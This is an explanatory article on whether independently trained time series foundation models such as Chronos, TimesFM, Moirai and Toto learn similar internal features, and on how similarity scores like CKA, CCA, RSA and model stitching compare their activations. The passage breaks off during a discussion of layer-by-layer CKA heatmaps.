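# Do independently trained time series foundation models learn similar internal features?

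## Time series foundation models and what it means to train them independently

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a building's hourly electricity use or a shop's daily sales. A time series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many such sequences from many fields so that it can forecast a new one without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. With classical methods such as exponential smoothing, the forecaster instead fits a separate small model to each series. Amazon (Chronos), Google (TimesFM), Salesforce (Moirai), Datadog (Toto) and Carnegie Mellon University (MOMENT) have released foundation models, and *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 25 from the preceding two years.

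The best time series foundation models forecast about equally well. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, compared models with a forecast that repeats the last season on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. On average, Chronos-2's error was 51.4 percent lower than that forecast's, and TimesFM-2.5's was 51.0 percent lower. Similar accuracy does not show whether two networks work alike internally, because one might track the length of a daily cycle while the other copies an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the present one.

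### From a window of past values to a forecast

Suppose an office building's electricity meter records 512 hourly readings, about three weeks' worth. Use rises every weekday morning, falls at night and gradually increases as summer arrives. The average is 200 kilowatts and the standard deviation is 50.

Series differ enormously in scale, so the first step is normalization. Chronos-2 subtracts the window's mean $\mu$ from each value $x$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and takes the inverse hyperbolic sine:

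$$\tilde{x} = \sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

This function is nearly linear around zero and grows logarithmically far from it, which keeps outliers from dominating the other values. A reading of 300 kilowatts, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 1.44.

The second step cuts the series into patches, short blocks of consecutive values. With 32 values to a patch, the building's window becomes 16 patches, each covering a day and eight hours. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a stack of layers reworks the vectors, and a last small network converts the result into a forecast. Most current models output quantiles: for each future hour, a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability $q$. If $y$ is the outcome and $\hat{y}$ the forecast, the training loss is

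$$q\,\max(y-\hat{y},0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat{y}-y,0).$$

At $q = 0.9$, a forecast 10 units too low has a loss of 9 and a forecast 10 units too high has a loss of 1, so the average loss is smallest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. Finally, the model reverses the normalization. If Chronos-2's raw output for the 0.9 quantile at some hour is 1.6, the forecast is $200 + 50\sinh(1.6)$, or about 319 kilowatts.

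The original *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) is closer to language modelling. It divides each value by the window's mean absolute value and rounds the result to one of about 4,000 evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. Each bin is a token, like a word in a fixed vocabulary. The building's 300 kilowatts becomes 1.5 and falls in a bin about 1.5 kilowatts wide. A standard language-model architecture then predicts the next token, and repeated sampling gives a range of possible futures. The loss does not depend on the distance between bins, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 2,000 is next to bin 2,001.

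### Layers, activations and features

Nearly all these models are transformers, and a transformer layer performs two main operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the sequence. From each patch's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and it stacks these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

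Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each patch receives a weighted average of the values from other patches. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare this to classical autoregression, which forecasts from a weighted sum of past values; unlike autoregression, attention recomputes the weights for every window. For the building, a patch that begins on Monday morning might put most of its weight on earlier Monday mornings. Each patch can draw on every other patch in an encoder, but only on earlier ones in a decoder. The layer's second operation, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each patch's vector separately.

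Each operation adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, examined Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Toto and Moirai, and could describe all five with one update rule. Leaving out the extra attention step that connects an encoder to a decoder, the rule for layer $\ell$ is

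$$\begin{aligned} G^{(\ell)} &= H^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{SA}\big(N(H^{(\ell-1)})\big) \\ H^{(\ell)} &= G^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N(G^{(\ell)})\big) \end{aligned}$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors for all positions after layer $\ell$, SA is self-attention and $N$ is a rescaling step.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. TimesFM-3 has 20 layers, and each activation has 1,280 numbers, according to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, so the building's 16 patches yield 320 activations, or about 410,000 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If the strength of the daily cycle is a feature, the projection $w^{\top}h$ of an activation $h$ onto some direction $w$ rises as the daily swing widens, in this series and many others.

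Training does not determine which direction will represent a given feature. Networks start from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect the seventh coordinate of one network's vectors to match the seventh coordinate of another's. The vectors may also have different numbers of coordinates. Any comparison therefore needs a score that does not depend on the choice of axes.

### How the designs differ

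The newest models in the main families date from 2026. Datadog released five sizes of *Toto 2.0* in June (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), and Google announced *TimesFM-3* on 31 August (Jain and Sen, 2026). Much of the published interpretability work uses older versions, which differ from these in more than size. The catalogue of the TS-Arena forecasting leaderboard (*Models*) also includes two less conventional designs. Time-MoE activates only some of its parameters for each token, and IBM's TinyTimeMixer (TTM) is not a transformer.

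| Model | Input and normalization | Architecture | Training objective | Parameters | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Quantized values; division by mean absolute value | Encoder-decoder | Cross-entropy on the next token | 20M–710M | 28 public datasets, about 84B observations; synthetic series |
| Chronos-2 | Patches; standardization, then inverse hyperbolic sine | Encoder | 21 quantiles | 120M | 23 real datasets; synthetic series |
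| TimesFM-3 | Patches of 32; per-series normalization | Decoder | 9 quantiles | 330M | Over 1T points: GIFT-Eval corpus, Wikimedia page views, Google Trends, synthetic series |
| Moirai 1.x | Patches of several sizes; instance normalization | Encoder | Likelihood of a mixture distribution | Up to 311M | LOTSA, about 27B observations |
| Moirai 2.0 | Patches of one size; instance normalization | Decoder | 9 quantiles | About 10M | 36M series, about 295B observations |
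| MOMENT | Patches of 8; instance normalization | Encoder | Reconstruction of masked patches | 40M–385M | Time-Series Pile |
| Toto 1.0 | Patches of 64; causal normalization | Decoder | Likelihood of a Student-t mixture | About 150M | 2.36T points: Datadog telemetry, public data, synthetic series |
| Toto 2.0 | Patches of 32; causal normalization, then inverse hyperbolic sine | Decoder | 9 quantiles | 4M–2.5B | 3.4T–5.0T points: Datadog telemetry, synthetic series |
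| Time-MoE | Single values | Decoder with sparse experts | Forecast error | 50M and up | Time-300B, over 300B points |
| TTM | Patches of varying length; instance normalization | MLP mixer | Squared forecast error | About 1M | Public datasets at several resolutions |

Instance normalization means rescaling each series by its own statistics, and causal normalization uses only values up to the current point.

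Models with the same family name can differ in design. Between Moirai 1.0 and 2.0, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoder with a decoder, used one patch size instead of several, and predicted quantiles instead of a mixture distribution. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes Chronos-Bolt, which has the encoder-decoder layout of the original Chronos but reads patches, standardizes its input and predicts quantiles. A result about "Chronos" could concern any of three quite different networks.

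Designs have also grown more alike across companies. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 both fill in a run of masked future patches in a single pass. For Toto 2.0, Khwaja and colleagues adapted this method from TiRex, a recurrent model, and took the inverse hyperbolic sine transform from Chronos-2. Toto 2.0 also scales attention queries in a way that appears in TimesFM-2.5. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 all alternate attention along time with attention across related series. Similar features in TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 would therefore be weaker evidence of independent discovery than the same similarity between the original Chronos and Toto 1.0.

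### Degrees of independence

Two models count as independently trained if they share no weights, even if their training runs differ only in the random seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so any difference between two such networks after training is due to chance.

Other pairs differ only in their training data. Ansari and colleagues trained a variant of Chronos-2 purely on synthetic series, which can be compared with the standard version. The T5 and GPT-2 versions of the original Chronos differ in architecture, since T5 is an encoder-decoder and GPT-2 is a decoder. Ansari and colleagues trained both on the same 10 million mixed series and 1 million synthetic ones, with the same tokens and loss. The original Chronos and Toto 2.0 differ most, in data, input encoding, architecture, objective and developer.

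In most comparisons between published models, several things differ and several are shared. Overlap in training data is the hardest to determine, because the developers draw on the same public archives.

The developers' documents show some of the overlap in training data. Chronos-2's 23 real datasets come from the training corpora of the original Chronos and of GIFT-Eval. Google Research lists the GIFT-Eval corpus among the training data for TimesFM-2.5, so TimesFM-2.5 should have trained on whatever Chronos-2 took from that corpus. TimesFM-3 uses the same corpus, excluding any dataset that overlaps with fev-bench, another public benchmark. Chronos-2's list also contains 100,000 web series labeled "Wiki", which are probably much the same as the Wikimedia page views that both TimesFM versions trained on. Three of Chronos-2's cloud-computing datasets come from a collection that developers of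 Moirai had published.

Benchmark leakage gives a rougher indication of how much training data the models share. In the fev-bench results that Ansari and colleagues reproduce, 28 percent of the tasks overlap with the training data of Moirai 2.0, 8 percent with that of TimesFM-2.5, 8 percent with that of Toto 1.0 and none with that of Chronos-2. These percentages do not measure the overlap between any two models' training data, since the 8 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and the 8 percent for Toto 1.0 could be different tasks.

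Toto 2.0 comes closest to independent training. Its base models trained only on Datadog's internal measurements (42.5 percent) and synthetic series (57.5 percent), with no public data. However, Khwaja and colleagues chose the architecture and data mix by accuracy on the GIFT-Eval validation set, so public data still influenced the design. The fine-tuned version of the largest model also trained on public data, which makes up 45 percent of its fine-tuning mix.

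Synthetic data brings a subtler kind of overlap. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that combine random trends and seasonal patterns, sample from Gaussian processes, or simulate autoregressions and exponential smoothing. Toto 2.0 uses a different generator, built around drifting trends, abrupt changes and long-range dependence. The two sets of series may share no examples, but the people who designed the generators had similar textbook ideas of what a time series looks like.

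### What could make two models alike

The simplest explanation for a similarity between two published models is that they trained on some of the same data. For example, if both trained on the London smart-meter readings in Chronos-2's corpus, they may have learned the same patterns in household electricity demand.

A shared architecture can also produce similarity. When patches are 32 hours long and the data has a 24-hour cycle, each patch starts eight hours later in the day than the one before, and the pattern repeats every three patches. Any network with 32-value patches receives this three-patch cycle in its input, regardless of what it learns. Different patch lengths create differences instead. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) compares Toto 1.0 with MOMENT and notes that the final patch covers 64 values in Toto 1.0 but 8 in MOMENT. For the office building, the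 Toto 1.0 patch would span more than two and a half days, and the MOMENT patch a single working day.

Normalization is easier to overlook. Suppose a second building's readings are always ten times the first building's plus 500 kilowatts. Standardization turns the two series into the same numbers, so any network that standardizes its input has the same activations for both series at every layer, even before training. If two such models both represent the series identically, that is no evidence that they learned anything in common. The original Chronos only divides by the mean absolute value, so the two series remain different. The first building's 300 kilowatts becomes 1.5, and the matching 3,500 kilowatts in the second becomes 1.4.

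The remaining explanation is the structure of time series themselves. A model can't forecast the office building well without capturing its daily cycle, level and drift at least roughly, so networks with nothing else in common might encode all of these. This is the explanation that would make a similarity interesting, but it is also the hardest to establish, because a comparison of published models seldom rules out the other three.

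### Four senses of "similar features"

Two models can be similar in at least four ways:

- They have similar geometry if series that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's.
- They carry the same readable information if a simple predictor can recover the same property, such as the period of a cycle, from the activations of each.
- Their individual features match if a particular direction in one model has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.
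- They share a mechanism if they use a property in the same way to produce the forecast.

The first three can hold without the fourth. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested nine models on artificial series with known properties, such as the slope of a trend. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear predictor estimated the property from the model's activations with more than 95 percent of the accuracy of a reference method that knew the underlying law. But when the researchers changed the property in the input, the forecasts changed by a median of only 46 percent of the correct amount. Two models can therefore both contain the slope of a trend and respond to it differently. They can also contain the same information in different features, since one network might represent the period along a single direction and another might spread it over a dozen.

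Whether independently trained models learn similar features matters for interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. This research is slow, and detailed work often covers one model at a time. Bao and colleagues removed components from all five of their models, but followed the residual stream layer by layer only in Chronos. Meanwhile, Google released TimesFM-3 less than a year after TimesFM-2.5. If features recur across models, researchers who find something in Chronos have reason to expect it in TimesFM-3 and some idea of where to look. Otherwise they have to start again with each release. How much similarity is enough depends on the purpose. Detecting a change of trend from a second model's activations only requires the information to be there, but correcting that model's forecasts by editing a feature requires it to use the feature as the first model does.

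## How the activations of two models are compared

The coordinates of two networks' activations do not correspond, so comparing the vectors number by number or averaging the cosine between them is meaningless. For example, rotating one network's two-dimensional vectors by 90 degrees can lower the average cosine from 1 to 0 without losing any information.

Several scores get around this, but they can disagree sharply even on a tiny example. Suppose a test set has four series. Each has a trend $t$, which is +1 if the series rises and −1 if it falls, and a seasonality $s$, which is +1 if the daily cycle is strong and −1 if it is weak. The four series cover the four combinations, and four models turn each series into two numbers:

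- Model A gives $(t, s)$.
- Model B gives A's vectors rotated by 45 degrees.
- Model C gives $(10t, s)$.
- Model D gives $(10t, ts)$.

The product $ts$ is uncorrelated with both $t$ and $s$ across the four series. A and C therefore share two features, while A and D share only the trend.

For any test set of $n$ series, let $X$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row contains one model's activations on the $i$-th series, and define $Y$ the same way for the other model. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns. Subtracting each column's mean removes any constant offset.

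### Centered kernel alignment

The most common score in this field is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum, over all pairs of series, of their dot product in one model times their dot product in the other. CKA is therefore high when the series that point the same way in one model also do so in the other. Rotating either model's vectors or multiplying them all by one constant leaves it unchanged.

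A and B therefore score 1. For A and C, $X^{\top}Y$ has 40 and 4 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 1,616. The denominator is about 2,263, which gives a CKA of 0.714. For A and D, the 4 becomes 0, the numerator falls to 1,600, and CKA is 0.707. Whether the weaker feature is shared barely affects the score. C and D score 0.9999 even though their second features are completely unrelated.

Kornblith and colleagues would defend this weighting because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and gradient descent tends to learn along such directions first. The weighting is reasonable for judging whether two layers are broadly alike, but poor for comparing particular features, since a later layer can apply large weights to a low-variance direction, which then affects the forecast. *Feature Evolution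 and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) likewise says that in image models, two layers with high CKA may encode different features.

### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. It looks for a direction $u_1$ in one model and a direction $v_1$ in the other along which the activations correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

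$$\rho_i = \max_{u_i,\,v_i} \mathrm{corr}(Xu_i,\, Yv_i)$$

The usual summary is the mean of the $\rho_i$. It stays the same under any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues that this property suits neural networks, because the next layer typically begins with a linear map. A and C now score 1, since both span $t$ and $s$. A and D score 0.5, the average of a correlation of 1 for the trend and 0 for the rest.

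A score that weights every direction equally also gives noisy directions as much weight as the others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score unchanged by invertible linear transformations takes the same value for all full-rank representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are test series. Activations in TimesFM-3 have 1,280 coordinates, so such a score would give no information about similarity on a test set of 1,000 series.

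Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is a compromise that first keeps only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, then averages the canonical correlations of what remains. The choice of this threshold can greatly affect the score. In C and D, the trend accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 percent. With a threshold of 99 percent, SVCCA discards the second feature of both, so each scores a perfect 1 when compared with A.

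### Distances and neighbors

Procrustes distance asks how closely one cloud of points can be laid over the other. After scaling both matrices to unit Frobenius norm, it is

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\|X - YQ\|_F$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. If the models differ in width, adding columns of zeros to the narrower one makes the comparison possible.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between every two series within each model. It then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

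$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Only the order of the distances counts. Mutual nearest neighbors (mKNN) discards even more. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ series closest to series $i$ in one model, the score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

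The table below gives the values for the example, using Euclidean distance for RSA and $k = 2$ for mKNN. The last row uses relative representations, which are introduced later, with all four series as anchors.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | A, B | A, C | A, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling | 1 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.9999 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
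| SVCCA, 99% of variance | As CCA, if the kept subspace stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling | 0 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| RSA | Anything that preserves the order of distances | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.5 |
| mKNN | Anything that preserves each point's neighbors | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative representations, mean cosine | Rotation, reflection, scaling | 1 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.9999 |

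The second feature affects RSA the most because RSA works with ranks. A scores 0.87 with C but 0 with D. In C and D, the series with opposite trends lie either 20 or 20.1 apart, and a rank correlation gives that difference as much weight as the difference between 2 and 20. Slight noise can therefore change the ranking. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) found that RSA gave low scores for the input embeddings of small recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed. Replacing the rank correlation with an ordinary one raised the scores almost to their maximum.

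### Relative representations

CKA and RSA compare whole tables of similarities. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, instead give each input a new set of coordinates. They choose $m$ reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by the cosines between its activation $e_x$ and those of the anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big)$$

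For forecasting models, the anchors might be a flat line, a steadily rising line and a few hundred real series. Each model, whatever its width, represents a series by $m$ numbers, which are the cosine similarities between its activations for that series and for each anchor, in the same order for every model. Cosines depend only on angles, so rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a model's activations does not change them. Adding a constant offset can change them, so the activations have to be centered first.

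Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors learned from different text. They used 300 anchor words and compared about 20,000 others. The average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from about 0.01 in the original coordinates to 0.86 in the relative ones. The overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbors in the two collections was more modest, averaging between 0.34 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same two models can therefore look nearly interchangeable or only loosely related, depending on the measure used.

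Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of score. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) applied relative representations to networks that forecast simulated physical systems, after standardizing each coordinate of the activations. In the four-series example, standardizing gives the weaker feature more weight. It turns C into A, so the similarity of A and C rises from 0.714 to 1, while that of A and D falls from 0.707 to 0.5. But if C's vectors had been rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have the same variance, and standardizing would leave the similarity of A and C at 0.714. Standardizing therefore makes the result depend on the axes again, which relative representations were meant to prevent.

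### Stitching

None of these scores involves running the rest of either network. Stitching does. It feeds one model's activations into the later layers of another and measures how well the hybrid performs. For two forecasting models it works like this:

1. Freeze both models and choose a layer in each.
2. Run a series through the first model, the donor, up to its chosen layer.
3. Convert the donor's activations with a simple map, usually linear, into vectors of the width that the second model, the receiver, expects.
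4. Let the receiver's remaining layers produce a forecast.
5. Compare the error with that of the receiver on its own.

Only the map between the two models' activations is fitted. It can be fitted directly to pairs of activations, without reference to the task. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) did this for pretrained image and text encoders in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, using a rotation after standardizing each coordinate. On CIFAR-10 images, classifiers reached 95 percent accuracy with the encoder they were trained on, 16 percent with another encoder's raw activations, and 93 percent when the rotation was applied to those activations. On a set of questions sorted by type, the figures were 87, 20 and 79 percent.

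The map can also be trained on the final output, with either the correct answers or the receiver's own predictions as the target. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can overstate similarity, because the map can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions. Matching the receiver's activations directly can understate similarity, because it penalizes errors in directions that the receiver's later layers never use. As a compromise, the paper trains the map so that the receiver's later layers also behave as they normally would.

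Grant raises a more basic objection. Imagine rotating the donor's activations so that the coordinates fall into two groups: those that affect the donor's own output and those that do not. A linear map computes each coordinate of the receiver's vector as a weighted sum,

$$z^{\text{receiver}} = \sum_{k \in \text{used}} w_k\, z_k^{\text{donor}} + \sum_{k \in \text{unused}} w_k\, z_k^{\text{donor}},$$

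and nothing in the fitting keeps the second group of weights at zero. Suppose Model A's later layers forecast from the trend alone, and seasonality merely happens to be present in its activations. A stitch could pick up $s$ and pass it to a receiver that relies on it. The hybrid would forecast well, and a researcher might conclude that both models use seasonality. Successful stitching shows that the information is available in the donor, which is closer to a probe's result than to evidence of a shared mechanism.

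Stitching also replaces the receiver's entire vector, so the map can succeed by producing one adequate vector for each outcome, without reproducing the variety that the receiver normally generates. Grant tested small recurrent networks trained to count symbols and then output the same number of responses. A stitch restricted to two dimensions transferred the behavior almost perfectly, whereas Grant's own method, Model Alignment Search, needed about four. Model Alignment Search learns a rotation for each network and swaps only a chosen block of the rotated coordinates. It tests swaps in both directions and within each network, which makes the block less likely to include unused coordinates, although Grant concedes that some may remain.

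When Grant compared recurrent networks with small transformers on the counting task, CKA and RSA suggested more similarity between the hidden states than the swaps, a stricter test, could confirm. Earlier work had found that this is because the transformers recount the symbols at every step, while the recurrent networks keep a running total.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between networks trained on unrelated tasks. They trained one network to recognize patches of color and stitched it into a network trained to read handwritten digits in greyscale. When they trained and tested the stitch only on color patches, it reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for the digit network on its own task. Stitching also worked when the donor was random noise grouped into ten clusters. The stitch only had to map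 ten clusters to ten regions of activation space that the receiving network could already tell apart.

Forecasting is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because the output is a set of quantiles for many future hours rather than one of ten labels. But a map trained on forecast error could still learn part of the forecasting task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a donor with random weights and testing how well the hybrid performs.

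### Difficulties peculiar to time series

Every score so far assumes that row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ describe the same thing. That is easy to arrange for two image classifiers but not for two forecasting models, because they may cut a series into pieces of different lengths. The office building's 512 hourly readings become 512 tokens in the original Chronos, 64 patches in MOMENT, 16 in TimesFM-3 and 8 in Toto 1.0.

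Averaging over all positions gives one vector per series but discards most of the information about timing. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* that some properties are tied to position. In the largest version of MOMENT, the first and last patches were enough to tell rising series from falling ones, whereas telling a flat series from a sine wave took the whole window. Averaging over 64 patches therefore dilutes the few that separate rising from falling.

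Using activations from only the final position is no better when one model is an encoder and the other a decoder. The final patch is the only one in a decoder whose activations depend on the entire window, but it has no special role in an encoder.

A compromise is to split the window into a few bins, average the activations within each, and concatenate the averages. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) does this for a language model, with eight bins of relative position. For the building, each bin would cover 64 hours, which is one patch in Toto 1.0, two in TimesFM-3, eight in MOMENT and 64 tokens in the original Chronos. The bin boundaries line up with the patch or token boundaries in all four models, but the vectors become eight times as wide. TimesFM-3's would have 10,240 coordinates, which makes it much harder to collect more test series than coordinates.

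Differences in input normalization can also distort the comparison. If the test series differ only in level and scale, a model that standardizes its input produces the same activations for all of them, while the original Chronos often produces different ones. Centering then makes the standardizing model's activation matrix all zeros, so CKA is zero divided by zero. Wiliński and colleagues found no place in MOMENT where series of different amplitudes separate, and they suspect that its input normalization is the reason. On a test set with widely varying levels, a low score between Chronos and MOMENT might reflect only this design choice rather than what either model learned.

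The choice of test series alone can determine how similar two models appear. Without the two weakly seasonal series, only the trend varies in the example, and models A, C and D have a CKA of exactly 1 with one another. Similarly, if half the test series are straight lines and half are large sine waves, any two models that separate the halves will score highly, however they treat the series within each half.

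Familiar data may also raise the similarity score. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text embedding models on common English words and found that they represented frequent words more similarly than rare ones. They attribute this to noise that shrinks as a model sees more examples. If the same is true of forecasting models, they will look more alike on hourly electricity demand, which is plentiful in public archives, than on data that few of them were trained on.

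### Controls

A CKA of 0.7 between two forecasting models means little without a baseline. The most informative baseline is the same pair of architectures with random weights. Any similarity between these untrained models comes from the input, the patching, the normalization and the residual stream. If the trained pair scores 0.7 and the untrained pair scores 0.6, training accounts for little of the similarity.

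Two models may resemble each other only because both still resemble the series they received, so it is useful to compare each model with the raw input too. Kucukahmetler and colleagues did this by computing relative representations of the observed trajectories and comparing each network with those. For published forecasting models, the fair reference is the normalized window, since that is what the first layer receives.

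The CKA between two networks that differ only in their random seed gives a practical ceiling. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of encoders for long-running records, measured this ceiling at about 0.88 and expressed every other CKA as a fraction of it. Encoders trained on older parts of the records reached 54 to 61 percent of the ceiling but kept only 2 to 10 percent of the predictive information in the encoder trained on recent history. An autoencoder, which had learned only to reproduce its input, reached 84.5 percent of the ceiling on one group of records and 91.6 percent on another. Two forecasting models could therefore have a high CKA because both retain the input well, without having learned the same things about the future.

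### Calibration for width, depth and sample size

Even unrelated activations do not score zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the covariances between two sets of independent random vectors with unit variance, squared and summed, come to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\widetilde{C}\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

on average, where $\widetilde{C} = X^{\top}Y/(n-1)$ and $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths. Each covariance is tiny, but there are $d_x d_y$ of them. For pure Gaussian noise of width $d$ in both models, linear CKA works out at about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,280 coordinates and 1,000 test series that is 0.56. Real activations usually vary mainly along a smaller number of directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width and falls with sample size.

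Wide vectors can inflate CKA even when the two representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations that share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, for example, 0.25. With the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider. The chance level of mKNN is much lower, at $k/(n-1)$, and does not depend on width. With ten neighbors and 1,000 series, it is about 0.01.

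Searching for the best-matching layers also biases the similarity score upward. Comparing TimesFM-3's 20 layers with the 24 layers of the largest MOMENT model gives 480 pairs, and the highest of 480 scores produced by chance will be well above a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs to search, so their highest scores tend to be higher.

To correct for all this, Gröger and colleagues estimate chance directly. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activations in one model sit opposite some other input's activations in the other, and recompute the score. In their simulations they do this 200 times, pool the results with the real score, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that about 5 percent of the pooled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

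$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

so a raw CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25. When the reported number is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and recompute the maximum each time.

Gröger and colleagues then reexamined the evidence for the hypothesis that representations converge as models improve, using 1,024 captioned images to compare 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the ability of its language model was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a similarity score derived from Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasizes small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Better language models matched the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbors,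 but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after the philosopher's interest in relations among things.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random noise explains the effect of width, because real activations are highly structured. In the 30 models they examined, wider activations let the extracted features be closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between them. If they are right, some of the rise in similarity with width is real, and a correction based on shuffling should not remove that part.

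Calibrated comparisons still need the untrained and raw-input controls. Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two models' activations for the same series, so calibration removes only the similarity that would exist without that pairing. Two untrained networks given the same building's readings would easily pass the test.

Time series also need a more careful shuffle, because the method assumes that rows are interchangeable, and patches or overlapping windows from the same series are not. Patches from one building's series resemble each other far more than patches from different series. Shuffling them individually would set the threshold too low and make ordinary similarity look significant. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. For forecasting models, that could mean exchanging whole series while keeping their patches in order. The threshold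 would then also account for any similarity that arises only because both models encode a patch's position in the window.

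## Layer-by-layer similarity in published forecasting models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to give a direct similarity score between any two of Chronos-2, TimesFM, Moirai and Toto. Researchers have computed CKA on published forecasting models, but only to compare layers within one model or different-sized models within one family. Their results show that large models from different developers have a similar internal layout, but they don't show that the models contain the same features.

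### Similarity maps of Chronos, MOMENT and Moirai

The fullest study is by Wiliński and colleagues, who asked three questions about similarity:

- How similar are models of the same size from different families?
- How do representations change with size within a family?
- How similar are corresponding layers of different models in one family?

They studied the original Chronos and Moirai 1.1, each in several sizes, and the largest version of MOMENT.

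They mainly used linear CKA, and saw similar patterns with cosine similarity and SVCCA. Cosine similarity is meaningful between layers of the same network because all the layers add to a single residual stream and so share coordinates. Two separate networks don't share coordinates, so cosine similarity can't be used to check the comparisons between model sizes, whose vectors usually also differ in width.

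The results are heatmaps in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. In the large models, bright squares along the diagonal show blocks of consecutive layers that all resemble one another. Wiliński and colleagues marked out three blocks in the 24 layers of MOMENT-Large (layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23) and four in the 24 encoder layers of Chronos-Large (1–4, 5–9, 10–13 and 15–22). Moirai-Large has two blocks, one covering roughly the first third of the network and the other the rest. All these blocks were identified by eye, although the paper also proposes an algorithm that would find blocks by applying a CKA threshold to every pair of layers.

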